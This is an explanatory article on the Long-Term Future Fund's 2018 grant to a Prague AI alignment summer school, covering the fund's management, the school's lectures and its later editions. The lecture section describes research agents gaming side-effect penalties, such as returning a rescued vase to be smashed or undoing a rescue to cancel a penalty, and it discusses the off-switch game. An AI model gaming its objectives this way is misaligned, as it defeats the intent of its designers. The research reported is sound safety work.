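# The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 Grant to the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague

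## What was the grant, and who made it?

In November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund within the effective altruism movement, gave Jan Kulveit $21,000 for the second year of a summer school in Prague. The school taught AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Kulveit received the full amount requested, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the payout report in which the fund's managers listed and explained the round's grants.

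Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members would rather leave the choice of charity to someone who studies the question full time. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, built a platform for them called EA Funds, which opened on 28 February 2017 (*Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, 2017). Donors pay into a pool with a theme, such as animal welfare, and the pool's managers decide where the money goes. The Long-Term Future Fund was the pool for humanity's long-run prospects, with an emphasis on risks from advanced AI, and Kulveit's grant was among its first ten. The fund has since closed, as Caleb Parikh, its last head, announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according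 to Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

### One manager with another job

CEA began with four funds and took all their managers from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) explains that CEA respected these evaluators most, and that their staff knew what Open Philanthropy already planned to fund, so they could see which gaps remained. At worst, a donation would just add to Open Philanthropy's own spending in the area, which CEA thought would still be a great outcome. Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy employee and CEA trustee, took on two of the funds, one for the long-term future and one for the effective altruism community.

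One reader objected in the comments that pooling donations would raise the smallest grant worth a manager's time, and that small projects would lose out. A CEA employee disagreed, partly because Beckstead had a good record of helping early-stage projects find money. For the next year and a half, the reader seemed closer to the truth. The fund made its first grant on 21 March 2017, paying $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new non-profit that gave researchers administrative and technical help. Beckstead noted in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) that the non-profit's founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. The fund then made no grants for sixteen months.

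Henry Stanley, who had donated through the platform, asked about the fund's inactivity in late January 2018 in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018). The fund's published balance was $348,167. CEA replied that managers had a great deal of discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants. In April, Stanley complained at greater length in *How to improve EA Funds* (2018) that 95% of all donations to the fund were still unspent. The delay made those donations less valuable. Effective altruist organisations had said in a survey that they discounted a donation arriving a year late by 12% on average, though Stanley wondered whether the true rate was that high, given how much cash was available. CEA held the money as cash, which earned nothing. Nobody had published a schedule, and the longer the money went unspent, the further a manager's plans might drift from what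 the donors had wanted. Stanley proposed making payouts about every three months, putting idle money in safe bonds, and being realistic about how much time the managers had.

Beckstead published his own update that April, saying that he was a few months behind his schedule and would pay out everything by 1 July. After that, he expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he knew and had supported before. He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for new, small projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he had no time to vet them and thought unvetted projects could do harm. He referred those applicants to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme. A request like Kulveit's would have been unlikely to succeed under this policy unless someone Beckstead trusted had strongly recommended it.

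The sharpest criticism came from Evan Gaensbauer (2018) on 23 July 2018, in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. EA Grants was closed to applications and had announced no reopening date, so small projects had no obvious place to apply for funding. Yet the fund's own web page discouraged donors who preferred established organisations, because the manager had a record of backing newer ones and would probably continue to. That is hard to reconcile with the April policy. Gaensbauer also noted that the managers of the other two funds had still made grants and kept their donors informed, although they too had busy jobs elsewhere. He urged CEA to appoint more managers and readers to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until something changed. One monthly donor commented that they would cancel their donation.

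The amount of money waiting in the fund is less clear than either critic suggested. Gaensbauer put the balance at over $1 million as of April, three times Stanley's figure for the same month. Stanley's April balances were probably out of date, since they match the January ones to the dollar for all four funds, and Beckstead mentioned an influx of cryptocurrency donations between January and April. But Gaensbauer's figure was too high. CEA explained in the comments under Gaensbauer's post that its March balances had included money it was still expecting, some of it from people who had entered large "donations" to test the website and never paid. The best guide is the roughly $917,000 that Beckstead had to give away that summer.

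Beckstead replied to Gaensbauer the same day that he had already recommended grants that would use up both funds. He wrote that he had made so few before then because Open Philanthropy, which had more money, could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make, so he focused his attention there. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find someone suitable. In a second reply, on 2 August, he disputed that anyone had ever promised donors a fund for new organisations, and said he had been undecided at the start about the balance between new and established ones. He conceded that "likely" was too strong a word on the web page and that "may" would have been right.

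CEA published the July grants a week after the complaint, and they did little to calm the critics. The fund's money went to four well-known organisations, in amounts listed in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018):

- $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment
- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality
- $162,537 to CEA itself
- $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice

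Beckstead set the sums roughly by number of staff, and suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He thought the recipients' work was much less short of funding than it used to be. An anonymous commenter complained that a paragraph and four bullet points were a thin justification for more than $1 million across the two funds. In *Summer MIRI Updates*, MIRI (2018) told its supporters that its share came from the fund's "departing administrator".

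His departure became public in August, when CEA published a statement of his reasons. The original plan was for him to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, which was expected to take little extra time. He came across few such grants, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget in these areas grew faster than he had expected. He could have looked for more, but thought his time was better spent on his main job. He wanted successors who could not make most of their grants any other way, and who would therefore have good reason to give the fund real attention.

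The July outcry does not appear to have forced Beckstead's resignation. He had told CEA that he was interested in stepping down when he drafted his April update, and CEA began looking for successors in late May. The criticism probably did affect how CEA replaced him. CEA acknowledged in October that feedback from donors and the community had largely inspired the changes, and Kerry Vaughan, who worked there at the time, wrote in 2021 that the problem would have taken much longer to address without Gaensbauer's post.

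### The committee

CEA announced the new management on 27 October 2018. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had co-founded Bellroy, became chair. The other four members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. By July 2019 CEA had announced, in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), that Wage would replace Fallshaw as chair.

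CEA favoured a team mainly because it expected five people to spend more hours than one person could on finding and vetting grants, to write fuller explanations afterwards, and to hear of more projects through their different contacts. It also wanted more people in the movement to get practice at grantmaking. It worried most that a team might fail to agree or fall into bad habits as a group. The fund's new managers were considering approval voting, in which each member marks every proposal they would accept. CEA called the arrangement a pilot and left the global development fund under a single manager as something of a control group.

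The new schedule addressed Stanley's complaint more directly. The committee would make grants three times a year, in November, February and June, and CEA would review the schedule after the summer of 2019.

A commenter on the announcement objected to the choice of members, asking which of the five was an expert in any field of research. The commenter argued that a funder of vaccine research would send each proposal to scientists with a record in that field, who could judge whether the methods suited the goal and whether another team was already doing the work, and would never rely on enthusiasm and good connections. Fallshaw replied that the committee would consult outside experts whenever it lacked the knowledge to assess a grant, and that he had chosen the members for their intelligence, knowledge and connections. The objection has most force for research grants. For a summer school, much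 of what a funder needs to know is whether the organisers can bring good teachers and students together, and wide connections are useful evidence on that question.

### The November round

The committee had about a month between its appointment and its first payout. It ran a very short application process because it wanted to finish before the giving season, the last weeks of the year, when many donors decide where to give. More than 50 smaller projects still applied. The committee granted $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 the fund had to spend.

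| Recipient | Purpose | Amount (USD) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Second year of the summer school | 21,000 | 22% |
| Ozzie Gooen | An online community of forecasters | 20,000 | 21% |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | AI Safety Unconference, an informal meeting beside the NeurIPS machine learning conference | about 4,500 | 5% |
| MIRI | Research on AI alignment | 40,000 | 42% |
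| Ought | A non-profit applying alignment ideas to real-world uses | 10,000 | 10% |

The committee had about $24,500 left over because it ran out of time to evaluate many of the smaller projects properly. It estimated that it would have been interested in giving about $250,000 to the smaller projects alone, twice what the fund held. When the managers answered donors' questions that December in *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?* (2018), one wrote that the team had "keenly felt the time pressure". Habryka reported spending about 12 hours on the round's investigations. Across 50 applications, that averages less than 15 minutes each, though presumably some got only a glance and others much more time.

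The unconference grant was unusual. The committee made it in Canadian dollars (CA$6,000), on condition that the organisers decided to go ahead with the event. It was also less than half of $10,000, which Habryka said in December was the smallest grant the fund could make. The largest grant went to MIRI. Fallshaw was spending nearly half of his working time on projects for MIRI and had until recently sat on its board. CEA mentioned in its October announcement that he worked at MIRI, but the published reasons for the grant do not cover whether he took part in the decision.

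The records of the round contain two small discrepancies. EA Funds lists five grants but gives the number of grantees as four. It also dates the payout to 30 November, while the date is 29 November in *November 2018*, the copy that Zhu, Toner, Fallshaw and colleagues (2018) published on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The amounts are the same in both records.

The committee sorted its grants into two groups, and the school was the largest item in the group for new or smaller projects. Kulveit's $21,000 was 46% of the $45,500 that group received. The group as a whole received nearly half of the round's money, and it was made up of the kind of applicant Beckstead had been turning away in April. Habryka expected the fund to keep giving about that share to such projects, and thought small projects were the ones short of funders.

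## What was the school that asked for the money?

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School offered a few days of lectures on AI alignment, and it had run only once when Kulveit applied to the fund. The EA Newsletter (2018) advertised the first school in its June issue, for 2 to 5 August at Charles University in Prague. The organisers were looking for researchers and postgraduate students interested in alignment. They promised sessions on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, on modelling agents that reason imperfectly, and on the latest approaches to alignment. The advertisement didn't give the number of places, and a participant's later account didn't give an attendance figure.

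### The organisers

The school was a project of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which three people had founded in 2016. In its strategy for 2018, the association planned a "Summer School of AGI Safety" for Czech and foreign participants. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) AGI safety was so new that most beginners had to learn the basics "without textbooks or teachers". The association hoped a school would get people with a background in mathematics, computer science or philosophy into research faster.

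It already had some experience running events. Its first big project was a 2016 conference with 122 participants, and in 2017 it handled the logistics for two workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality, which drew 60 people from many countries. The strategy also argued for Prague on economic grounds. Czech salaries were too low for members to do much good by donating part of their pay, but low local costs made research and events cheap. A conference cost significantly less there than in Berlin or London, and much of Germany was four or five hours away by road. The association estimated that it could carry out all its 2018 projects in full for 500,000 Czech crowns, or about $23,000 at that year's exchange rate, which was slightly more than Kulveit's grant for the second school.

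The organisers' individual roles are harder to establish. The payout report names only Kulveit, and neither the strategy nor the advertisement names any individual organiser. The best evidence about Kulveit's colleagues comes from later years. Anna Gajdova, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovařík and Kulveit signed the announcement of the 2026 school. ÚFAL's *Deep Learning Seminar, Summer 2018/19* (2019) lists an April 2019 session on value learning at Charles University led by Gavenčiak, who works on computer science theory and AI safety. Gavenčiak may well have helped with the first school too, but these records do not confirm it.

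### What the lecturers taught

The fullest account of the teaching is *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, a summary that one participant posted the following week. The participant was trying to recall about 15 hours of talks and warned that the summary was incomplete. It leaves out some speakers. Daniel Filan, one of the lecturers, gave feedback on the summary, so the parts about Filan's talks are probably the most reliable.

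Filan was a student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley (EA Newsletter, September 2018). Filan's main subject was value learning, in which an AI system works out what people want by watching what they do. Ambitious value learning aims to learn people's preferences about the long-term future, while narrow value learning aims to learn only their subgoals, such as wanting a clean kitchen.

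The standard tool was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. Filan covered two methods:

- The Bayesian method starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates those probabilities as it observes behaviour. This is too slow in practice, because the system has to solve a whole planning problem for each candidate it considers.
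- The maximum entropy method assumes that people take better paths exponentially more often. If one path is worth 2 units more than another, a person is about seven times as likely to take it. The calculations are easier to approximate.

Filan also gave reasons not to work on value learning. The methods were inefficient, the true reward might not be among the candidates, and other problems might be more urgent. It is often unclear what counts as an action, for example in a football game. The most serious difficulty is that the reward inferred from people's behaviour depends on how rational they are assumed to be. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to stay or may have misread the timetable, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

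Another weakness of standard inverse reinforcement learning is that it assumes the person doesn't know they are being watched. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models the person and the AI as two players who both try to maximize the person's reward, which gives the person a reason to teach. A related model, the off-switch game, shows why an AI that is unsure what people want might let them turn it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for a person who will allow the action only if it is good is worth 5 on average. The argument fails if the person can't tell whether the action is good or bad.

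Daniel Braun's lecture was about how people fall short of perfect rationality. He measured the effort of thinking by the information needed to get from a starting point to a decision. Picking one option out of eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits of information, and picking one out of 1,024 takes 10. A sensible agent with limited resources therefore weighs the value of a better choice against the effort of finding it. Filan added that people seem to plan in layers, settling on "go to the airport" before thinking about which shoes to put on. The usual model of human error, in which people choose worse options less often, doesn't account for this, so an AI that relied on it could misread what people wanted.

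Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, gave two talks on agent foundations, the theory of what an ideal reasoner would be like. The first seems to have confused part of the audience, and several people asked Demski afterwards what it had meant. It compared two sets of axioms for rational choice. Under Savage's axioms, an agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its values. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, the same preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and values, so the line between what an agent believes and what it wants is partly arbitrary. The participant took this as a challenge to AI designs that keep beliefs and values separate and update only the beliefs. Demski's second talk surveyed more generally the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

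These were the field's concerns in 2018, and none of the talks in the summary was about language models.

### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, lectured on side effects. Her main idea came from a paper published two months earlier, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which looked for a general way to stop an AI system from doing needless damage while it pursues its goal. If a robot carrying a box knocks over a vase it could have walked around, the broken vase is a side effect, but eggs broken to make an omelette are not, because there is no other way to make one. Nobody can list in advance everything a system might needlessly damage, so the researchers wanted a penalty that would work without a list.

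Krakovna explained in a blog post, *AI Safety* (2018), why the existing penalties had unintended effects. One kind penalized the agent for making it impossible to return to the starting state. This gives the agent a reason to stop a person from eating sushi, since eating can't be undone. If the task itself requires something irreversible, the agent receives the full penalty for that step and no further penalty for then breaking a hundred vases.

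The other kind measured the distance between the actual world and the world as it would have been without the agent. This solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But a distance is the same in both directions, so the agent is penalized as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt could lift it off, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened by default.

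Relative reachability keeps the comparison with the default but asks what the agent has made harder to reach. The penalty is

d(S; S′) = Σₛ max( C(S′; s) − C(S; s), 0 )

S is the current state of the world, and S′ is the default, the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. C(S; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from S to another state s. The formula adds up how much less reachable the agent has made each possible state than it would have been by default. The "max" sets gains to zero, so making one state easier to reach can't compensate for making another harder to reach.

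The paper includes an example with two vases and an agent whose goal is to do nothing. There are four possible states, and a broken vase stays broken. In the simplest version, C is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't.

| Can the agent still reach this state? | By default, both vases intact | After breaking vase 1 | After breaking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
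| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **2** | **3** |

Breaking the first vase makes two states unreachable, for a penalty of 2. Breaking the second makes one more unreachable and raises the penalty to 3, so the agent still has a reason to avoid breaking it. A penalty for losing the starting state would be 1 in both cases.

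A second version of C also counts time by multiplying by a discount for each step the agent needs. With a discount of 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81. The penalties in the example then become 1.9 and 2.8.

Counting states is a crude way to measure damage. The vases in the example are identical, but the penalty for breaking the first is twice the penalty for breaking the second. With ten vases there are 1,024 states, and the penalty would be 512 for breaking the first vase and 1 for breaking the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps using weights learned from human feedback, though that brings back some of the work the method was supposed to save.

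The agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus the penalty times a number, β, that sets how much side effects matter. Breaking eggs cuts off states just as breaking vases does, so the agent makes the omelette only if the reward for it exceeds β times the penalty. In a later version of the paper, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever worked best according to the designer's true preferences. Outside an experiment, a designer who could score behaviour that way would have much less need for the penalty.

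The paper tested the idea in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocked the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move cost a point. The short route pushed the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one left it where the agent could move it again. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route. The agent that was supposed to preserve the starting state took the short one, because neither route let it return both itself and the box to where they began. In the conveyor belt world, the agent with the distance penalty did put the vase back, and the agent preserving the starting state took somebody's sushi. The relative reachability agent rescued the vase and left the sushi alone.

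This was a proof of concept. The authors had built the conveyor belt world specifically to expose bad incentives. They calculated the penalties with full knowledge of each environment, but real environments have far too many states to go through one by one. Krakovna also acknowledged that people might care about some effects that leave every option open, which the formula would miss.

The later version of the paper reports another problem. With the version of C that counts time, the agent went back to returning the vase to the belt. A rescued vase is a few steps further from being broken than one that has already fallen, so the rescue incurs a small penalty, which the agent can cancel by undoing it. The fix was to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a step means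 a crash, and spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty compared with that.

Krakovna was presenting her own unfinished research, and the participant left the lecture with two open questions: how to calculate the default, and how well any of this would work for AGI. Both were still on her slides in early 2019, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. Another question on the slides was whether measuring side effects was useful at all, if an agent could learn to avoid them from human feedback. Two years later, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) still described the do-nothing default as resting on an assumption that a "non-action" exists. By then Krakovna had moved on to a related measure based on the agent's ability to carry out future tasks, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021).

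### The other event in Prague

Prague hosted a second alignment event that autumn, the AI Safety Camp, from 4 to 14 October. A visitor to an AI conference in the city that August wrote in *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018) that Prague was "rapidly becoming a hub for effective altruists in Europe", and gave the school and the camp as examples. People mixed the two up. For example, the participant who summarised the school's lectures first called it a "camp" in the title, and changed this after a commenter, apparently one of the organisers, pointed out the difference.

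The commenter explained that the school followed the format of an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks and social events but little time for independent research. The camp was nearly all independent research, with no talks by senior researchers and no university backing. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, and a co-author had made the same distinction in their report on the first camp, held in Gran Canaria that April. The camp had no teachers. Small teams chose a research question, prepared online for about six weeks, and then worked on it for ten days. They could write to experienced advisers, and Krakovna was among those who gave feedback on proposals.

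The two events were also meant for somewhat different people. The camp was for those who had already decided that alignment mattered and knew enough to start work, while the school took researchers who were still exploring. Attending the school before the camp would make sense, but in 2018 applications for the October camp closed on 4 July, a month before the school began, so nobody could hear the lectures before deciding whether to apply.

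Still, the Czech association that ran the school also helped organise the October camp, and the commenter reported a substantial overlap in participants. The commenter thought the organisers might one day try combining the two formats.

The camp's results were much easier to see. The Gran Canaria edition cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of its 21 participants, excluding some items the organisers paid for themselves. Within weeks, Linsefors and the co-author could report that one team had won funding to continue its work, another was writing a paper, and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. A student who spends four days listening to lectures may benefit just as much, but finishes without a project.

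## Why did the committee fund the school, and how strong were its reasons?

The committee explained the grant in four sentences, a little over 100 words, in the payout report that EA Funds published. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Introducing potential researchers to the technical problems of AI safety is valuable, if the teaching is well run.
2. By "well-run" the committee meant that a school has good teaching material, good students and smooth organisation.
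3. The first school seems to have gone well, judging by public materials and by what some committee members knew privately about participants and their experiences.
4. The second school will therefore probably be well run too, and deserves support.

The most important step in the argument is the first, that a few days of lectures could help turn someone into a researcher. The committee stated this as a belief, and its report gave no evidence for it. The definition of "well-run" doesn't supply any, because it covers only what goes into a school. A school could have good lecturers, able students and smooth logistics without changing what anyone went on to work on.

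Outsiders could partly check whether the first school went well. The committee didn't name its public materials, but anyone could judge the content of the lectures from one participant's long summary, which had been online since August. The summary is mostly about the talks, so the committee probably relied on what its members had heard privately about the students and the logistics. The committee didn't say how many members knew participants, how many participants they knew, or what those people had told them. This feedback may also have been skewed, because the students who stay in touch with a funder of AI safety work may be the ones who most enjoyed a school on AI safety.

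The committee also had little time to see what effect the school had. It wrote of "last year's iteration", but the school had ended less than four months before the grant. Members could have known whether students liked the lectures, but they could hardly have known whether the lectures had changed what anyone worked on.

It is reasonable to expect a good second school after a good first one, provided the same people run it. The committee didn't discuss the organisers' plans or say who would teach in 2019. It also gave no budget, target number of students or measure of success, and didn't say whether the school would go ahead without the grant. The Czech association had put the cost of all its 2018 projects at about $23,000, so a donor might fairly have asked what $21,000 would buy for a single school. The grant might have covered the whole event, or only what fees and other funders didn't.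 Donors also couldn't work out the grant per student, which would be $525 for 40 students and $210 for 100.

### A very short application process

The explanation was thin partly because the process was rushed. On Wednesday 21 November, Habryka announced that applications would close that Saturday, in a notice listed on the Effective Altruism Forum with *Long Term Future Fund* (2018). The fund paid the grant five or six days after the deadline, depending on which of the two recorded payout dates is right.

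The committee didn't publish an explanation of how the school would affect the far future, but it had asked applicants to explain this about their projects. A committee member said so in the comments under the forum copy of the EA Funds report, and added that the individual answers were very valuable in making decisions. Kulveit's answer may have contained a much better case for the school than the committee published.

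In a public question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund on 20 December, one manager wrote that the hours spent on a grant should depend on its size and on how much the team already knew about the people, the project and the field. By that rule the school needed little attention, because the request was small, the field was the one the managers knew best, and some of them had already heard about the event. An unknown applicant with an equally good plan would have needed more of the managers' time, which was scarce. Habryka spent 12 hours on the round, probably more than most of the other managers, since Habryka expected to put more time into the fund than they did.

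Funding the school didn't reduce the money given to any other applicant that month, because the fund had some left over. It did take some of the managers' limited time, though perhaps not much.

The next round was slower. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), applications stayed open for about a month, then for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers chose 21 grantees through independent voting and discussion, and gave them $875,150 in total.

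### Judgement instead of a scorecard

Habryka told donors in the December session not to expect a scoring system, and compared the work to a venture capitalist's. Competence, track record and neglectedness all counted, but Habryka mainly asked whether a project addressed something important and whether the applicant's plan would work. Habryka would not recommend an able applicant whose plan rested on assumptions Habryka didn't share. Another manager broadly agreed, though the managers expected to look for different things.

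Habryka admitted that judging applications without a rubric made it harder for applicants to guess their chances, but he thought a rubric would tempt them to chase points and prestige. He also thought the managers would learn less from a rubric than from predicting how each project would go, since they could later compare their predictions with the results and improve their judgement.

That last benefit requires a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. The committee published none for the school beyond its confidence that the event would be well run. It could have written, for example, that it expected five of the students to be working on AI alignment within two years. Habryka may have had such a number in mind, but donors had no published number to compare the results with.

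The published reasons also don't much resemble Habryka's method of asking how a plan would lead to something important, because they are about the quality of an event. The committee had five managers and gave its reasons in one short paragraph, so it may have included only those that all five accepted.

### Relying on people the managers knew

The committee based all three grants to small projects partly on private contact. It had dealt directly with some of the unconference's organisers, and some members had discussed the forecasting community with Ozzie Gooen. It relied on private contact again in the next round, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) justified a $50,000 grant to Lucius Caviola, for research at Harvard, partly by noting that "an EA academic we trust" had a positive impression of him.

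Habryka made a good case for working this way in a debate with Kulveit, the school's own grantee. In *Request for comments*, Kulveit (2019) proposed a platform on which volunteers would evaluate ideas for new projects. Habryka replied that, going by experience at the fund, the most useful thing nine times out of ten was a five-minute judgement from one particular person. Habryka had repeatedly seen evaluators who didn't know a field spend hours on an application and still misunderstand it. Habryka also thought that whether a project was good usually depended on its team. These points apply to a summer school, because someone who attended can describe in five minutes what the teaching and the other students were like, which the fund couldn't learn from an application form.

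The drawback is that donors have to take the judgement on trust. They can't tell whether a recommendation was well informed or just friendly, or whether anyone spoke to a student who had been disappointed. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who stepped down as the fund's chair in 2023, wrote that the wider community still had "fairly little insight" into its operations.

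Applicants without connections may lose out as well. Kulveit wrote that people at the core of the movement could simply share a document with a few of the right people, while those further out struggled to get honest feedback and usually learned little from a rejection. *EA is vetting constrained*, a forum post from early 2019, argued that grantmakers had too few staff to check new projects properly, so they fell back on prestige and safe choices. It described a funder that had interviewed a new organisation and turned it down. The funder then explained that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on "the strength and quality of references".

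But an open call for applications doesn't always turn up many good candidates who had been overlooked. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for projects that support the movement itself, replied to the post that the fund had found all its earlier grantees through personal networks, and that its first open call drew fewer applications than the managers expected. They had time to spare, funded perhaps a quarter of the applicants, and were fairly confident that about half weren't good enough. The Long-Term Future Fund had more than 50 applications and very little time, so it was much more likely to miss a good applicant its managers didn't know.

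As a partial remedy, one applicant rejected in the November round suggested letting individual donors see the applications. A committee member liked the idea and proposed a checkbox that applicants could tick to have theirs published. Donors might then have been able to see Kulveit's plan and budget for the school.

The private knowledge mattered because it let the committee approve the grant when it had little time. None of this is evidence that Kulveit won the grant through friendship, since a stranger could have confirmed that the school had taken place, with lecturers from DeepMind and MIRI.

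### Could a badly vetted project do harm?

Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund alone until that autumn, would have thought it risky to approve a grant in a hurry. In the April 2018 update that Gaensbauer quoted at length, Beckstead explained that he worried less about wasting money than about the harm a poor project could do. It might represent important ideas badly, or it might fail but carry on anyway and keep a better project from taking its place.

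A summer school carries both dangers. Many students first meet the field there, and a bad week could convince a talented mathematician that AI alignment isn't a serious subject. A mediocre school that came back every year could also discourage anyone from starting a better one nearby. The first danger was smaller here because the committee was funding a repeat and had some idea of how the 2018 school had gone.

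The committee's private knowledge of the school was close to the trusted recommendation Beckstead had wanted for such requests. In this case the new managers seem to have kept much the same standard of evidence as he had, but the five of them could hear about more projects than he could alone.

Kulveit shared Beckstead's worry and wanted more vetting than the school had probably received. Kulveit argued that a startup's losses are limited, but that one project with a large, hidden downside could outweigh the good done by many others. Kulveit proposed a platform where two reviewers would each spend two to five hours on an idea, one looking for problems and the other for benefits. The public would then have a week to comment, and a panel would rate the idea. Habryka thought this far too elaborate and preferred an open discussion on the forum, where reviewers could comment on whatever they knew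 about.

Habryka was surely right about the November round as a whole, since two such reviews for each of 50 applications would have taken between 200 and 500 hours. But the fund could have afforded two reviews of the school alone. They would have taken 4 to 10 hours. One questioner in the December session valued the managers' time at $300 an hour, which puts the cost at $1,200 to $3,000, or 6% to 14% of the grant. Even one hour spent asking for a budget and a target number of students would have answered some of the obvious questions.

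### Were small projects short of money?

Caution also does harm if good projects go unfunded in the meantime, but Beckstead didn't expect that to last. In July 2018 he hoped that EA Grants and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had just invited proposals, would pay for new projects. He thought that once those programmes matured, most projects still unfunded would be ones the funders had judged less promising.

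A commenter under the forum copy of the payout report thought the gap was much larger, estimating that small, new projects for the long-term future lacked more than $1 million, counting only those that seemed robustly worth funding. The commenter argued that people missed this because they had absorbed slogans about the field needing talent more than money, or about Open Philanthropy having plenty of money. Those slogans fitted established organisations, which are limited by how fast they can hire and grow. Small, unproven projects are more likely to lack money, along with advisers and people who can vouch for them, and giving more to established organisations does not help them.

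The commenter may well have been Kulveit, though this is unconfirmed. The comment drew on unpublished work by the strategy team of the first AI Safety Camp, and in the signed proposal of March 2019, Kulveit made a similar argument about new projects and trust. If Kulveit wrote the comment, the praise for the fund for filling the gap came from someone who had just received $21,000 from it. The distinction between small and established projects would still be just as useful, and it didn't originate with Kulveit, since another member of the camp's strategy team credited it to Justin Shovelain. But Kulveit's authorship would be a reason to treat the $1 million figure more cautiously, because it was a personal estimate with no list of projects to support it.

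The committee's experience gives the argument some independent support. It gave Ought only $10,000 because Ought was limited more by hiring than by money. A manager in the December session thought that funding a small project's modest needs could have a higher expected value than adding the same amount to a large organisation's budget, although the best existing organisations set a high bar. Another commenter said that failed applications are a greater burden on small groups, because their most important people have to write them.

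The committee had been interested in $250,000 worth of small projects in November, and guessed from this that it could find around $800,000 worth a year. Its interest was based on first impressions from a rushed process, and some of the projects would presumably have looked worse on closer inspection. One committee member was comfortable giving small projects about $1 million with the fund's existing methods, but would have wanted other funders to contribute beyond that.

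## What did the school go on to produce?

The second school, which the $21,000 helped to pay for, is the hardest edition to document. The clearest public mention of it is in a notice for a different event, *Epistea Summer Experiment* (2019), which advertised a week-long workshop on group rationality in the countryside near Prague, starting on 28 July 2019. The workshop's organisers said they had planned it so that people could also attend the "Human-Aligned AI event". Applications for the workshop closed on 19 May, so the school must have had its dates by that spring.

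That only shows a plan. Better evidence that the second school took place is the fund's record of a 2022 grant, which describes that summer's school as the third, so there must have been exactly one between 2018 and 2022. This doesn't show who taught in 2019, how many people came or what they thought of it, and little else about that year is readily available.

The numbering also confirms most of the later editions. The organisers called the 2024 school the fourth, the 2025 school the fifth and the 2026 school the sixth, and each number confirms that the previous school took place. There is no such confirmation yet for the sixth. The organisers announced it for 13 to 16 July 2026, before they had confirmed the speakers, and the announcement shows only that they intended to hold it. There was no school in 2020, 2021 or 2023, and the organisers don't explain the gaps in their later announcements.

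The organisers reached a much larger audience with the third school. *Open Thread 226* (2022), a weekly post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, put the school first among its news items that May. It described a three-day event in August, but the fund's record lists four days. An undated event listing headed *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, probably for the same edition, gives the venue as Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study. The organisers now expected students to understand deep learning and reinforcement learning beforehand. They also invited researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics who wanted to apply their knowledge to alignment.

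The fourth school ran from 17 to 20 July 2024 and the fifth from 22 to 25 July 2025. By then the programme included small-group workshops, expert panels and time to brainstorm projects, as well as lectures. This made the format a little more like the AI Safety Camp's, though the school was still mainly for teaching.

### From value learning to language models

A student from 2018 would have found much of the 2026 programme unfamiliar. The organisers planned to cover post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Their examples were character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and values, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They also planned sessions on interpretability, the study of what happens inside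 a model.

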